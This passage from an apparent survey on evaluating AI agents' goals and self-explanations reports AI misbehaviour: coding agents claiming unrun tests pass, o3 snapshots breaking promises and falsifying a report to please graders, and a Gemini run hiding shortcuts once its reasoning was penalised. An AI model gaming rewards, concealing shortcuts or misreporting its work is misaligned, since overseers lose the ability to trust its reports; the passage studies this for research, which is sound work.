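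Intention is also harder to assess when an agent has several goals. The counterfactual definitions can handle this, as in the case where Bob hates Alice, but they require testing combinations of outcomes, and the number of combinations grows quickly. The quotient considers one event at a time, so an agent that sacrifices some of one goal for another appears only partly committed to each.

### Newer work on language models

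*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses incompetence by comparing an agent with the best it could do given its own abilities. The score is 0 for an agent that does no better than a baseline making no use of its capabilities, and 1 for an agent that makes full use of them:

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (E[R_π_c*] − E[R_π₀])

R is the result on the task, π is the agent's policy, π₀ is the baseline, and π_c* is the policy that makes full use of the agent's capabilities c. One of the tasks is to build a tower from blocks. Suppose random choices produce a 20 cm tower, the tallest possible tower is 100 cm, and a model that measures badly could build one of at most 60 cm. If that model builds a 50 cm tower, its score is (50 − 20)/(60 − 20) = 0.75. Measured against the tallest possible tower, its score would be only (50 − 20)/(100 − 20), or about 0.38.

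The formula resembles the intention quotient, but both ends of the scale are different. It requires a separate estimate of what the agent can do, and if that estimate is too low, a lazy agent will look diligent. It also measures effort towards an assigned goal, so it cannot show which other goal an agent with a low score was pursuing.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests a language-model agent that moves around a grid in several ways. The researchers first check the agent's abilities, since constant failure may mean only that the task is too hard. They then change the grid without changing its difficulty and see whether the agent behaves differently. They also use grids with more than one goal. Finally, they use probes, small programs trained to read information from a network's internal activity, to look for information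 about the goal before and after the agent reasons. Probing could help with cases like the misread speed sign. If the agent went to the wrong square and its internal activity also placed the goal there, the likely explanation would be a false belief rather than a different aim.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no such programme can measure goal-directedness objectively. Behavioural measures depend on assumptions about what goals and agents are, and probes depend on an interpretation of the network's internal states. The trolley and philanthropist examples support the first point, since choosing different variables or alternatives changed the answer. But many disputes about an agent's aim are narrower. If people agree that the question is whether the CoinRun agents were after the coin, they can test this by moving the coin, which gives different results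 for the two agents and which anyone can repeat.

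## Testing what language-model agents say about their own aims

An observer can ask a language-model agent why it did something. Such an agent is a language model (a program that produces text) connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line. It can write a plan before it acts, its reasoning while it works, and an explanation or a report afterwards. The language model therefore supplies candidate aims itself, whereas an observer has to supply them for a self-driving car.

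A language-model agent's explanation of its own aims is itself output from the network whose behaviour is in question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such explanations are unlikely to come from genuine introspection. They could still be accurate, just as people sometimes guess their own motives correctly. Researchers therefore compare what a model writes about itself with what it does.

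### Looking for a known influence

One test checks whether a model's explanations mention an influence that researchers introduced. The researchers ask the model a set of questions, then ask them again with an addition that should not affect the answers, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If an answer switches to C, the remark probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The score is the share of switched answers whose explanations mention the remark.

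Suppose 60 of 200 answers switch to C. Fifteen of the explanations mention the professor, and the other 45 argue for C on its merits. The score is 15/60, or 25%.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues popularized a test of whether a model's explanation mentions what influenced its answer in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They biased prompts to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by suggesting a wrong answer or by arranging the worked examples so that the correct option was always (A). Accuracy on 13 reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and only one of the 426 explanations they reviewed mentioned the bias. Anthropic repeated the test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) with models that write out long reasoning before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek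 R1 did so 39% of the time.

A low score can partly reflect chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that a model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question again. Suppose asking the 200 questions a second time without the professor's remark moves ten answers to C. Then about ten of the 60 switches had nothing to do with the remark, and their explanations correctly left it out. Excluding those switches, the score would be 15/50, or 30%. Researchers can correct for chance by asking each question many times.

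Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) raise another problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Tests of this kind work by tricking a model or catching it in an error, and better models are harder to trick. A model that ignores the professor's opinion gets no score. The paper predicts that the signal will disappear as models improve, which seems too strong. A capable model may ignore a professor's opinion and still be influenced by other things, such as its beliefs about how someone will grade its work.

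### Predicting other answers from the explanation

The other main test is counterfactual simulatability, and *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) gives the standard definition. A reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and then predicts the model's answer to an altered question. Altered questions do not count if the explanation gives the reader no basis for a prediction. "Precision" is the share of the remaining predictions that match the model's actual answers. "Generality" is a separate score for how far the explanation applies beyond the original question.

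Suppose a model's answer is that a 45-year-old man does not have heart disease, and its explanation is that he has no chest pain during exercise. The reader then sees descriptions of ten similar patients. Two of them leave out exercise, so the reader makes no prediction for those patients. The reader uses the stated rule to predict the model's answers for the other eight and gets six right, so the precision is 6/8, or 75%. In both mistakes, the patient was much older and the model's answer changed. Age evidently affected the model's answers, but the explanation did not mention it.

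The 2023 paper found that models' explanations had low precision, and that precision did not correlate with how plausible the explanations seemed. A more plausible explanation may therefore be no better a guide to the model.

A precision of 75% can also flatter the explanation, because the reader might have done as well without it. Newer studies therefore ask for two predictions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes them as

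ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′)

ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

where P is the predictor, x is the original question, y is the model's answer to it, x′ is the altered question and e is the explanation. The explanation's contribution is the difference in accuracy between the two. Mayne and colleagues divide this difference by the room for improvement, and call the result normalised simulatability gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

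If a predictor is right 80 times out of 100 without the explanations and 86 times with them, the NSG is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. A score of 100% means the explanations allow perfect prediction, and a negative score means they mislead the predictor.

The result depends on how researchers alter the questions. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from the earlier work, a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and its explanation compares their weights. The reader must then predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Even if the explanation is perfectly faithful, the reader could still fail, because the answer depends on the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing real cases from the same dataset that differ from the original in at most two features.

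### Evidence that self-explanations help

Mayne and colleagues provide the best evidence so far in favour of self-explanations. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. The questions asked for yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has diabetes, whether an employee will leave soon, or whether a car should swerve to hit one group of pedestrians instead of another. Five language models, including some of the 18, made the predictions.

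Every model's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11% to 36.5%). The conclusion was the same when the predictors saw the model's written reasoning instead of the explanation meant for users.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced the explanations with ones from a different model that had given the same answer. These were less helpful for predicting the original model, even when the other model was stronger. If self-explanations were only plausible stories, a stronger model should have been able to write equally useful ones. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But a model's judgements and explanations may instead draw on the same learned associations, and so agree without any introspection. This distinction doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the model.

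Even the best explanations, though, left about two thirds of the predictors' mistakes uncorrected. Some also made predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B. Because each model answered each question only once, some of these cases may reflect random variation in the models' answers.

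Mayne and colleagues also looked for signs that models were hiding prejudice. In the task of predicting people's incomes, a highly misleading explanation was about 1.4 times as likely when the altered question changed the person's education, and 1.25 times as likely when it changed their occupation. Changing the person's sex, race or age made no difference. They interpret this pattern as difficulty describing complicated judgements, which fits the results better than concealment does.

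It is less clear how far the results extend. The predictors were language models, which may pick up on wording that people would miss. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses human participants alongside models for this reason, and asks them how difficult the predictions seem. The results also concern yes-or-no judgements about short descriptions, which are much simpler than an hour of work by an agent.

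### Omissions and false reasons

Defenders of self-explanations can object that omitting an influence is different from stating a false aim. Every explanation is selective. A diner who chose a restaurant partly because it was first on the list has not lied by saying they wanted good Thai food. Similarly, a model that follows the professor's remark may still be trying to answer correctly, since professors are often right.

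The objection is right about aims. A mention rate of 25% shows that explanations are incomplete, but it doesn't show that the other 75% state a false aim. Many of them probably do give false reasons, though. In 45 cases the explanation argued for C on its merits, but the answer had been different until the professor's remark was added, and the remark would not have changed it if the merits had decided it.

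One can test a stated reason by changing a detail it doesn't depend on and checking whether the answer changes. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a driving dilemma in which going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to go straight, explaining that since the numbers were equal it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The principle applied equally to both versions, so it cannot have decided both answers. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on this question.

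The men died in both versions. That would fit a preference for sparing women, but a single pair of answers is weak evidence. Repeating the dilemma many times with different groups would show whether the pattern is real.

### Plans, actions and reports

Agents that work for many steps leave more evidence than a single answer does. A coding agent often lists what it will do before it starts and reports what it did when it finishes. In between, the software around it logs every command, so the log does not depend on the agent's account.

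Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these records in 5,851 sessions in which real developers used coding agents, mostly Claude Code. They sorted every planned step, logged action and reported action into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then calculated how far each agent departed from its plan:

Divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

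P is the plan, |P| is its number of steps, and L is the log. LCS is the length of the longest sequence of steps that appears in the same order in both, even if other steps come in between. Suppose an agent plans to read a settings file, write an update to a program and run the tests, but the log shows it reading, writing, reading again and writing again. Two of the three planned steps appear in order, so the divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

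Across the 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log, the average divergence was 0.36, and the agents dropped 27.7% of their planned steps. These figures are approximate. They miss some divergence because an agent that planned to edit one file and edited another is scored as following its plan, since both actions count as writing. They also include some false divergence because some steps counted as dropped were never planned. A language model extracted the plans, and a check by hand found that 33 of the 171 steps it listed were not in the agent's text.

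Dropping a planned step is weak evidence that an agent's stated aim was false. An agent that planned to update a program may read the settings file, find that no update is needed, and skip that step while keeping the same goal. This measure checks only whether the agent followed its planned steps. Developers were no more likely to change the agent's code later when it had departed from its plan (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35).

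The final reports referred to 9.4% of the actions in the log. Most of the omissions were unavoidable, because a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. A developer who reads only the report learns little about how the agent worked. When a language model tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone, it scored 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match.

Unsupported claims are a more serious problem. In one report, the agent wrote "All tests pass" when it had only searched through the test files, not run them. In another, the agent said it had created a pull request (a proposal to merge code), but the log contained no command that would create one. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found support for 36. A language model judging the same claims accepted 66, so automated checks may accept many unsupported claims. They chose the sample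 to cover different kinds of verdict, so it cannot be used to estimate the overall rate of supported claims, and they draw no conclusion about that rate.

Their most striking claim is that reports drift back towards the plan when the agent departs from it. They measure this with what they call a repair index, where R is the sequence of actions the report implies:

Repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

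If the agent in the example reports that it read the file, updated the program and ran the tests, all three reported actions match the plan, but only two match the log. The index is 3/3 − 2/3, or 1/3. Across 2,327 sessions, the index had a correlation of 0.55 with divergence.

At least part of this correlation follows from the arithmetic of the index. When an agent carries out its whole plan in order, the log contains every planned step, so whatever in the report matches the plan must also match the log. The index therefore cannot be positive unless the agent departs from its plan, however it writes its reports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the three sequences, but that does not remove the effect. They could find out how much of the correlation is real by pairing each plan and log with a report from another session and recalculating it.

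An agent can also describe its situation correctly and then act against that description. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents moving around grids described in text. They estimated what the agents believed about the grid by asking them and by reading their internal activity. The agents often had more reliable information about their position and the value of each move than their behaviour reflected. Even an accurate report of such an agent's beliefs could therefore be a poor guide to its next move.

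Okcu and colleagues also took the beginning of an agent's written reasoning from one decision, inserted it into another, and forced the agent to choose. The agent's action followed the inserted reasoning. This shows that reasoning written before an action influences what the agent does, which is better evidence than any explanation written afterwards could provide. The reasoning may still leave out other things that influence the action.

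### Testing aims against a known answer

None of these studies used a model whose aim was known in advance. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), researchers at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, came closer. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they investigated whether reinforcement learning teaches models to seek high scores from the grader, the automated process that scores their work during training. A model that seeks high scores behaves just like one that aims to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards the right things.

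Asking a model about its aims does not establish what they are. In one case, a model had to choose between what the user wanted and what the grader wanted. It sided with the user, which looked like loyalty, but its reasoning was that graders would reward that choice.

Højmark and colleagues instead changed what the model believed, in these steps:

1. They generated thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards one thing and another party wants the opposite. In one version, the grader prefers a compact way of building lists in code, and users prefer ordinary loops.
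2. They generated a matching set with the preferences reversed.
3. They trained one copy of the model on each set. The documents described only what each party wanted and never how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences, and compared how often each used the compact style.

If the model writes compact code in 90% of cases when only the grader prefers it, and in 30% when only users do, the gap in favour of the grader is 60 percentage points. A model that served users would write compact code more often in the second case. Changing only the grader's preference would not have shown whether the model serves the grader or users, because a model might assume that users like whatever the grader likes.

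To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. For the version trained to please the grader, it measured an 81-point gap between the grader and users. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already favoured the grader and pleasing users was the least thoroughly learned of the three aims. That explanation is plausible, but with a new model nobody would know the right answer, so a similar error could go unnoticed.

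They then applied the method to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. In the most revealing task, the agent must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but then needs it to finish the job. The table shows how often the agent broke its promise.

| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
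|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both snapshots broke fewer promises in the second condition, whereas a model that followed OpenAI's leadership would have broken more. The gap was much larger for the late snapshot than for the early one, both in this test and in a second one where the agent could succeed only by falsifying a regulatory report.

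The promise is a statement of what the agent will do, and under one belief it was a very poor predictor of what the agent did. The late snapshot kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that graders reward honesty, so testing it only under that belief would have missed the problem.

The written reasoning was informative but incomplete. It often made the choice explicit, and in one transcript the model planned to break the promise before making it. But in tests designed to bring out this behaviour, the early and late snapshots discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model took actions aimed at the grader without mentioning the grader in its reasoning.

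The main concern about the method is that the documents evidently changed more than the intended beliefs. For the early snapshot, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. Since both sets had this effect, it does not explain the difference between the two conditions. A small difference would be harder to interpret, because the model might have failed to recall the documents during the task. The upward trend also comes from a single training run, and Højmark and colleagues caution that other runs could differ.

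### When training rewards the explanation

All of these tests assume that nobody has trained the model to pass them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes what happened when Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes its tests and does nothing else.

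A passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a model from a small training run that did not contribute to any product. Over the run, open discussion of shortcuts in the model's reasoning, measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Meanwhile, features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common.

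If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Frequency of shortcut-related terms (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |

An auditor who counted the terms would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by about a quarter. In a comparable run where the process that assigned the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts at roughly the same rate. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although two small runs are little evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere.

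A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and training will favour whichever is easier. Once training rewards an explanation for how it reads, the explanation stops being evidence about the agent. The same would happen if a developer trained a model on users' ratings of its explanations or rewarded it for mentioning hints. A model rewarded for mentioning hints could learn to mention every hint in the prompt, including those that had no effect on its answer, and would then get a perfect score on the first test.

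Rewarding a model for how well its explanations predict its other answers would be less risky. The model could raise its score by describing itself more accurately or by behaving more consistently with its description, and either would be an improvement. But it might learn to behave consistently only on the kind of question the test uses, so researchers would still need to keep some kinds of question out of training. Google cites the accident as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

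## Whether an explanation lets people predict the agent

Some researchers measure predictability by asking people how predictable the agent seems. *CausalXRL* (2026), for instance, asked participants whether they agreed with the statement "I feel I can anticipate the agents' next moves". A more direct method is to ask people what the agent will do and then check whether they were right.

*ReShap* (2026) comes closer to this. Participants saw a moment from an Atari game and a readable version of the agent's policy, and had to work out the next action. A correct answer shows that they understood the readable policy, but they can predict the agent this way only to the extent that the readable policy matches the real one.

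### Four things to predict

Gyevnar and Towers set out four prediction tasks, which they illustrate with a small grid world. Villagers grow crops, skeletons try to kill everyone else, and soldiers protect the villagers and fight the skeletons. An agent controls one of the soldiers. In the example, a skeleton threatens the only villager, and the soldier goes north to help.

The simplest task is to predict the next action. Participants first study explanations of the soldier's behaviour in other scenes, such as charts of the value it assigns to each move. They then look at the map and choose north, south, east, west or attack. The correct answer is the action the agent's policy selects, so responses are easy to check. But the task reveals little about whether participants can predict longer stretches of behaviour, and an agent may take thousands of actions in pursuit of one goal. A participant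 may correctly answer "north" but wrongly believe that the soldier is running away.

To test goal prediction, researchers train several soldiers on different rewards. One learns to protect the villager, another only to kill skeletons, and a third to die as soon as possible. Participants see an explanation of one soldier's behaviour and pick its goal from a list. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) uses this task with the game *Ms. Pacman*. The correct answer is the goal the researchers rewarded, which may differ from the one the agent learned. For example, if a CoinRun agent was rewarded for reaching the coin but learned to head for the end of the level, a participant who recognised this would be marked wrong.

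Sub-goal prediction covers the agent's next few actions. The options might be to cross the nearest bridge, to kill the skeleton in front, or to go to the skeletons' cave. Because sub-goals have no true label, a participant's score measures agreement with whoever labelled the scenes. Suppose a scene is labelled "cross the nearest bridge" because the soldier crossed it, but the soldier was chasing a skeleton that happened to cross. A participant who answers "kill the skeleton" is then right about the agent but marked wrong. Researchers could test the label by rerunning the scene with the skeleton elsewhere and seeing whether the soldier still crosses.

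In the remaining task, participants predict which change to the scene would make the soldier act differently. The options might be removing the nearest skeleton, removing the farther bridge and moving the villager. The researchers check the answer by making the change and running the policy. In the example, moving the villager three squares closer gives the soldier time to attack the nearest skeleton. If participants have to find the smallest change that works, checking takes a lot of computation. The task is a good test of telic explanations, even though it does not ask for a purpose, because these explanations imply how the agent would act in other circumstances. Tests of counterfactual simulatability apply a similar idea to language models.

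### Measures for teams

Gyevnar and Towers also propose measures for people and agents who work together, including the team's score. Suppose a person controls the villager, and the soldier explains that it is about to cross the bridge because a skeleton is coming from the south. The villager can then move closer, so that the soldier can fight nearby while the farming continues. If such explanations help, the team should finish with a higher score, although a good team may score well without them.

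The other measure is the number of conflicts, which occur when teammates misunderstand each other, attempt the same job or get in each other's way. Without explanations, the soldier and the villager might stay side by side for safety and leave the crops untended. Conflicts are harder to measure than scores because researchers must decide what counts as a conflict in each environment.

Neither measure directly tests prediction. A villager who just did what the soldier's messages implied could improve both without being able to predict what the soldier would do next.

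### Scoring the answers

Suppose 80 people do the goal task, choosing from the three goals above, and the soldier's true goal is to protect the villager. Forty people see an explanation, and 28 of them (70%) answer correctly. The other 40 see no explanation, and 20 of them (50%) answer correctly.

Someone who picked at random would be right a third of the time. The usual correction is:

Corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

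This gives (0.70 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) = 0.55 for the group with the explanation and 0.25 for the group without. A score of 0 is no better than random guessing, 1 is perfect, and a negative score is worse than guessing. *MuseBench* (2026), a test for AI models, uses the same correction to compare questions with different numbers of options.

However, the group without an explanation may have done well because most people already expect a soldier to protect villagers. *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (2024) measured such expectations by asking people to infer a player's goal before seeing the player move. An explanation should get credit only for what it adds to these expectations, which is why Gyevnar and Towers recommend a no-explanation group in every study. In the example, the explanation adds 20 percentage points, which is a normalised gain of 40% on the measure that Mayne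 and colleagues used for language models. Studies that use language models as the predictors also need this comparison, because the models can bypass the explanation, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) points out.

The gain in accuracy from seeing an explanation can be misleading on its own. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a language model to behave more consistently with its own stated rules. The accuracy of predictors who never saw the rules then rose from 73.0% to 78.5%, which left less room for the explanations to improve predictions. The explanations' score fell as a result, even though users would welcome a more predictable model. Studies should therefore report accuracy with and without explanations, as well as the difference.

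Counting correct answers also treats a lucky guess like a confident prediction. Researchers can instead ask for a probability for each option and calculate the Brier score:

Brier score = Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability the participant gave to option i, and yᵢ is 1 for the true option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. If the true option is protecting the villager, a participant who gives it 70%, killing skeletons 20% and dying 10% scores 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14. A participant who gives the same options 40%, 35% and 25% also favours the right answer but scores about 0.55. Giving each option a third scores 0.67, and being certain of a wrong answer scores 2.

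### What to compare the explanation with

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that doing better than no explanation is too easy a test, so they also compare informative explanations with empty ones. In their chess study, a program recommended moves after participants made mistakes. Depending on their group, participants got no explanations, empty ones such as "This move is the most advantageous", or informative ones such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." They then had to find, without help, the move that the program would rate best in new puzzles.

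Scores were higher for people who were faster and made fewer mistakes. The average was 0.129 after informative explanations, 0.102 after empty ones and 0.110 after none. The difference between informative and empty explanations was statistically significant, but informative explanations were not significantly better than none. A strong chess player could do well on this test without knowing anything about the program, so the results are better evidence about learning chess than about predicting an agent.

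The same problem affects any test in which the agent is usually right, because participants can work out the right answer and ignore the agent. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, dealt with this by balancing cases where the model was right against cases where it was wrong. They also made participants answer every question, so that an explanation could not look good by applying to only a few easy cases. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* instead tells participants to guess the model's answer even if they think it is wrong.

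Hase and Bansal found that, even with the cases balanced, students correctly predicted 71% of an income classifier's outputs before seeing any explanations. Of the five explanation methods tested, only LIME, which lists the most influential inputs with weights, clearly improved on this, by 11 points. If a study reported 75% accuracy with explanations and had no baseline, the explanations would look successful even though people could have made most of the correct predictions without them.

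### Leakage

An explanation can also improve people's predictions by giving away the answer. For example, "The soldier is going north to protect the villager" states both the soldier's next action and its goal. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call this leakage. To detect it, they hide the question and check whether a predictor can work out the model's answer from the explanation alone. They then calculate the average gain in accuracy separately for explanations that leak and explanations that do not, and average the two results.

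Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 30 points, while the other 20 raise it by 5. The plain average is 25 points, but the adjusted score is 17.5. Leaking does not make an explanation bad. Hase and colleagues estimate that human-written explanations leaked about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another, because people naturally mention the thing they are explaining.

A simpler solution is to test people on cases the explanations did not cover, as Hase and Bansal did, or to withhold explanations during the test, as in *Evaluating Explanations* (2020). Otherwise, next-action prediction cannot be used with explanations that mention the next action, and the task of changing the scene cannot be used with many that describe what would have changed the decision.

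Asking participants to predict the agent's goal cannot test a telic explanation, because the explanation already states the goal. Researchers can instead tell participants the goal and ask what the agent will do in a new situation. For the braking car, they could explain that it brakes to let pedestrians cross, show an empty crossing, and ask whether the car will brake.

### A tank game with fourteen decisions

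In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) ran an early study of this kind on 124 participants with no AI background. The agent controlled a tank and had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points, so a random guess at its choice had a 25% chance of being right.

One group saw only the game and the score. Another also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the scene that most affected the agent's calculations. A third saw reward bars instead, which show the future points the agent expected from each option, divided into types such as damage to friendly forts. The last group saw both the maps and the bars. At every decision point, participants predicted the agent's choice before they saw it and the explanation for it, so an explanation could help them predict only later decisions.

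No group got better over the session, and the value of the explanations depended heavily on the situation:

- At four decision points, at least 75% of the people without explanations were right, so there was little left to explain.
- At two others, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than random guessing.
- At three more, the group with both kinds of explanation did worst and the group with none did best.

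Yet when participants described at the end how the agent worked, the group given both kinds of explanation did significantly better than the group given none (p = 0.005). Evidently, people can know in general what an agent prioritizes and still be unable to predict its next action.

### Sokoban and the choice of baseline

Alshehri, Miller and Vered (2023), in *Explainable Goal Recognition*, tested explanations of a goal recogniser, a program that watches an agent and estimates how likely each possible goal is. Their agent played Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes to storage places in a warehouse. After each move, the explanation method compares the recogniser's probabilities for two goals, g and g′:

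Weight of evidence = log [P(g) / P(g′)]

If the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.20, the weight is log 2, or 0.69. To explain why the goal is g, the method points to the move with the highest weight. To explain why it is not g′, it points to the move with the lowest weight and adds what the agent would have done if g′ had been its goal.

Sixty participants watched six ten-second clips and predicted the player's goal. Half of them saw these explanations and did better than the others, with a p-value of 0.05, which is the usual threshold for significance. The researchers excluded the answers of 22 people who finished in under two minutes, but do not make clear whether those people were among the 60. Both groups also saw the recogniser's own answer, so the study may mainly show that explanations helped people decide whether to believe the recogniser.

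The method also has a flaw: it treats the move with the highest running total as the most important, rather than the move that added the most weight. In one of the paper's examples, the weights after four successive moves were 0.28, 0.51, 0.69 and 0.85. The method picks the last move, which added only 0.16, over the first, which added 0.28. An explanation can apparently help people even when it cites the wrong evidence.

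*Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024), a longer report on the same method, gives a p-value of 0.03 for a Sokoban study with 65 valid responses. The study is probably not an independent replication, since its average satisfaction ratings match those from 2023 to two decimal places.

The 2024 report also describes a new experiment, in which 280 people estimated the probability that a vessel was heading for each of three ports. The researchers scored these estimates with the Brier formula. The report describes 0 as the worst score, but by its formula 0 is the best. One group had no help, a second saw the recogniser's output, and two more saw the output with explanations. One of these last two groups was told what the vessel would have done if it had been going elsewhere.

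People who saw only the recogniser's output did worse than people with no help (p = 0.002), partly because they accepted its mistakes. The fullest explanations made people much more accurate than the output alone did (p < 0.001), but it is uncertain whether they made people more accurate than no help did (p = 0.1). The explanations may mostly have corrected errors that the recogniser had caused. A study with only the output group as its baseline would not have shown this. The four groups did about equally well on a separate question, whether to send the Coast Guard.

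### Finding the cause of a failure

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) asked people to work out why an agent had failed. The agents made coffee in a game world with odd ingredients such as lava, so that people could not guess the answer from common sense. Each agent had trained in surroundings that never changed, and it failed after the researchers moved, removed or blocked an object.

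The explanations came from a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will change after an action. Singh and colleagues trained a second network to infer the earlier situation from an action and its result. This network starts from the action that the agent should have taken and generates the scene in which the agent would have taken it.

All 70 participants watched a video of each failure and saw four snapshots from it. For 37 participants, each snapshot came with a picture of what the agent had expected. Participants then chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. The table adds the correction for guessing.

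| Change to the scene | Correct with explanation | Correct without | Corrected, with | Corrected, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27.0% | 3.0% | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Essential object moved | 86.5% | 33.3% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Essential object blocked | 62.2% | 27.3% | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Essential object removed | 83.8% | 42.4% | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% | 0.63 | 0.22 |

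Each of these effects was large and statistically significant. But when the missing object was not part of the recipe, almost three quarters of the people with explanations still failed to identify the cause.

The pictures may also have revealed the answer. If a snapshot shows an empty space and the picture beside it shows a stove there, the participant only has to spot the difference. That is fine for repairing a fault, but it does not show that the participant could predict the agent in a new situation. A third group could have seen an ordinary picture of the unchanged surroundings. If that group had done equally well, the benefit would have come from the comparison rather than from anything particular to the agent's world model. Singh and colleagues suggest that their explanations could help people change an agent's behaviour by rearranging its surroundings, but they did not test this.

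### Good predictions from false accounts

A person can correctly predict what an agent will do from a false account of how it works. At one decision point in the tank game, a participant without explanations correctly predicted the target "because it is the lowest health of all of the enemy objects." The agent actually compared the future points it expected from each option and had no rule about choosing the lowest health. At an earlier decision point, another participant also predicted that the agent would target the enemy with the lowest health and was wrong, as were at least 77% of participants.

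A true explanation can also be too hard to use. Anderson and colleagues deliberately did not simplify their explanations, and participants who saw both kinds took longer at every decision. They ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. One complained that it was "confusing all around to figure out the main factor". The group's poor predictions at some decision points are not evidence that the explanations were false.

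As with the car that brakes for painted stripes, only scenes where the true and false explanations predict different actions can expose the error. Suppose participants are told that the soldier protects the villager, but it actually attacks the nearest skeleton. If the nearest skeleton is also the one threatening the villager in nine of ten test scenes, participants who trust the false explanation will still score 90%.

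When people predict badly, researchers can have a program use the explanation to predict the agent instead, as in the tests of fidelity. If the program predicts well, the explanation is probably accurate but too hard for people to use, and a clearer presentation or more time might help. If the program also predicts badly, the explanation is wrong or leaves out something important.

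## How user satisfaction compares with accuracy

Asking people what they think of an explanation takes much less work than testing their predictions. The usual questionnaire is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Metrics for Explainable AI*.

### What the questionnaire measures

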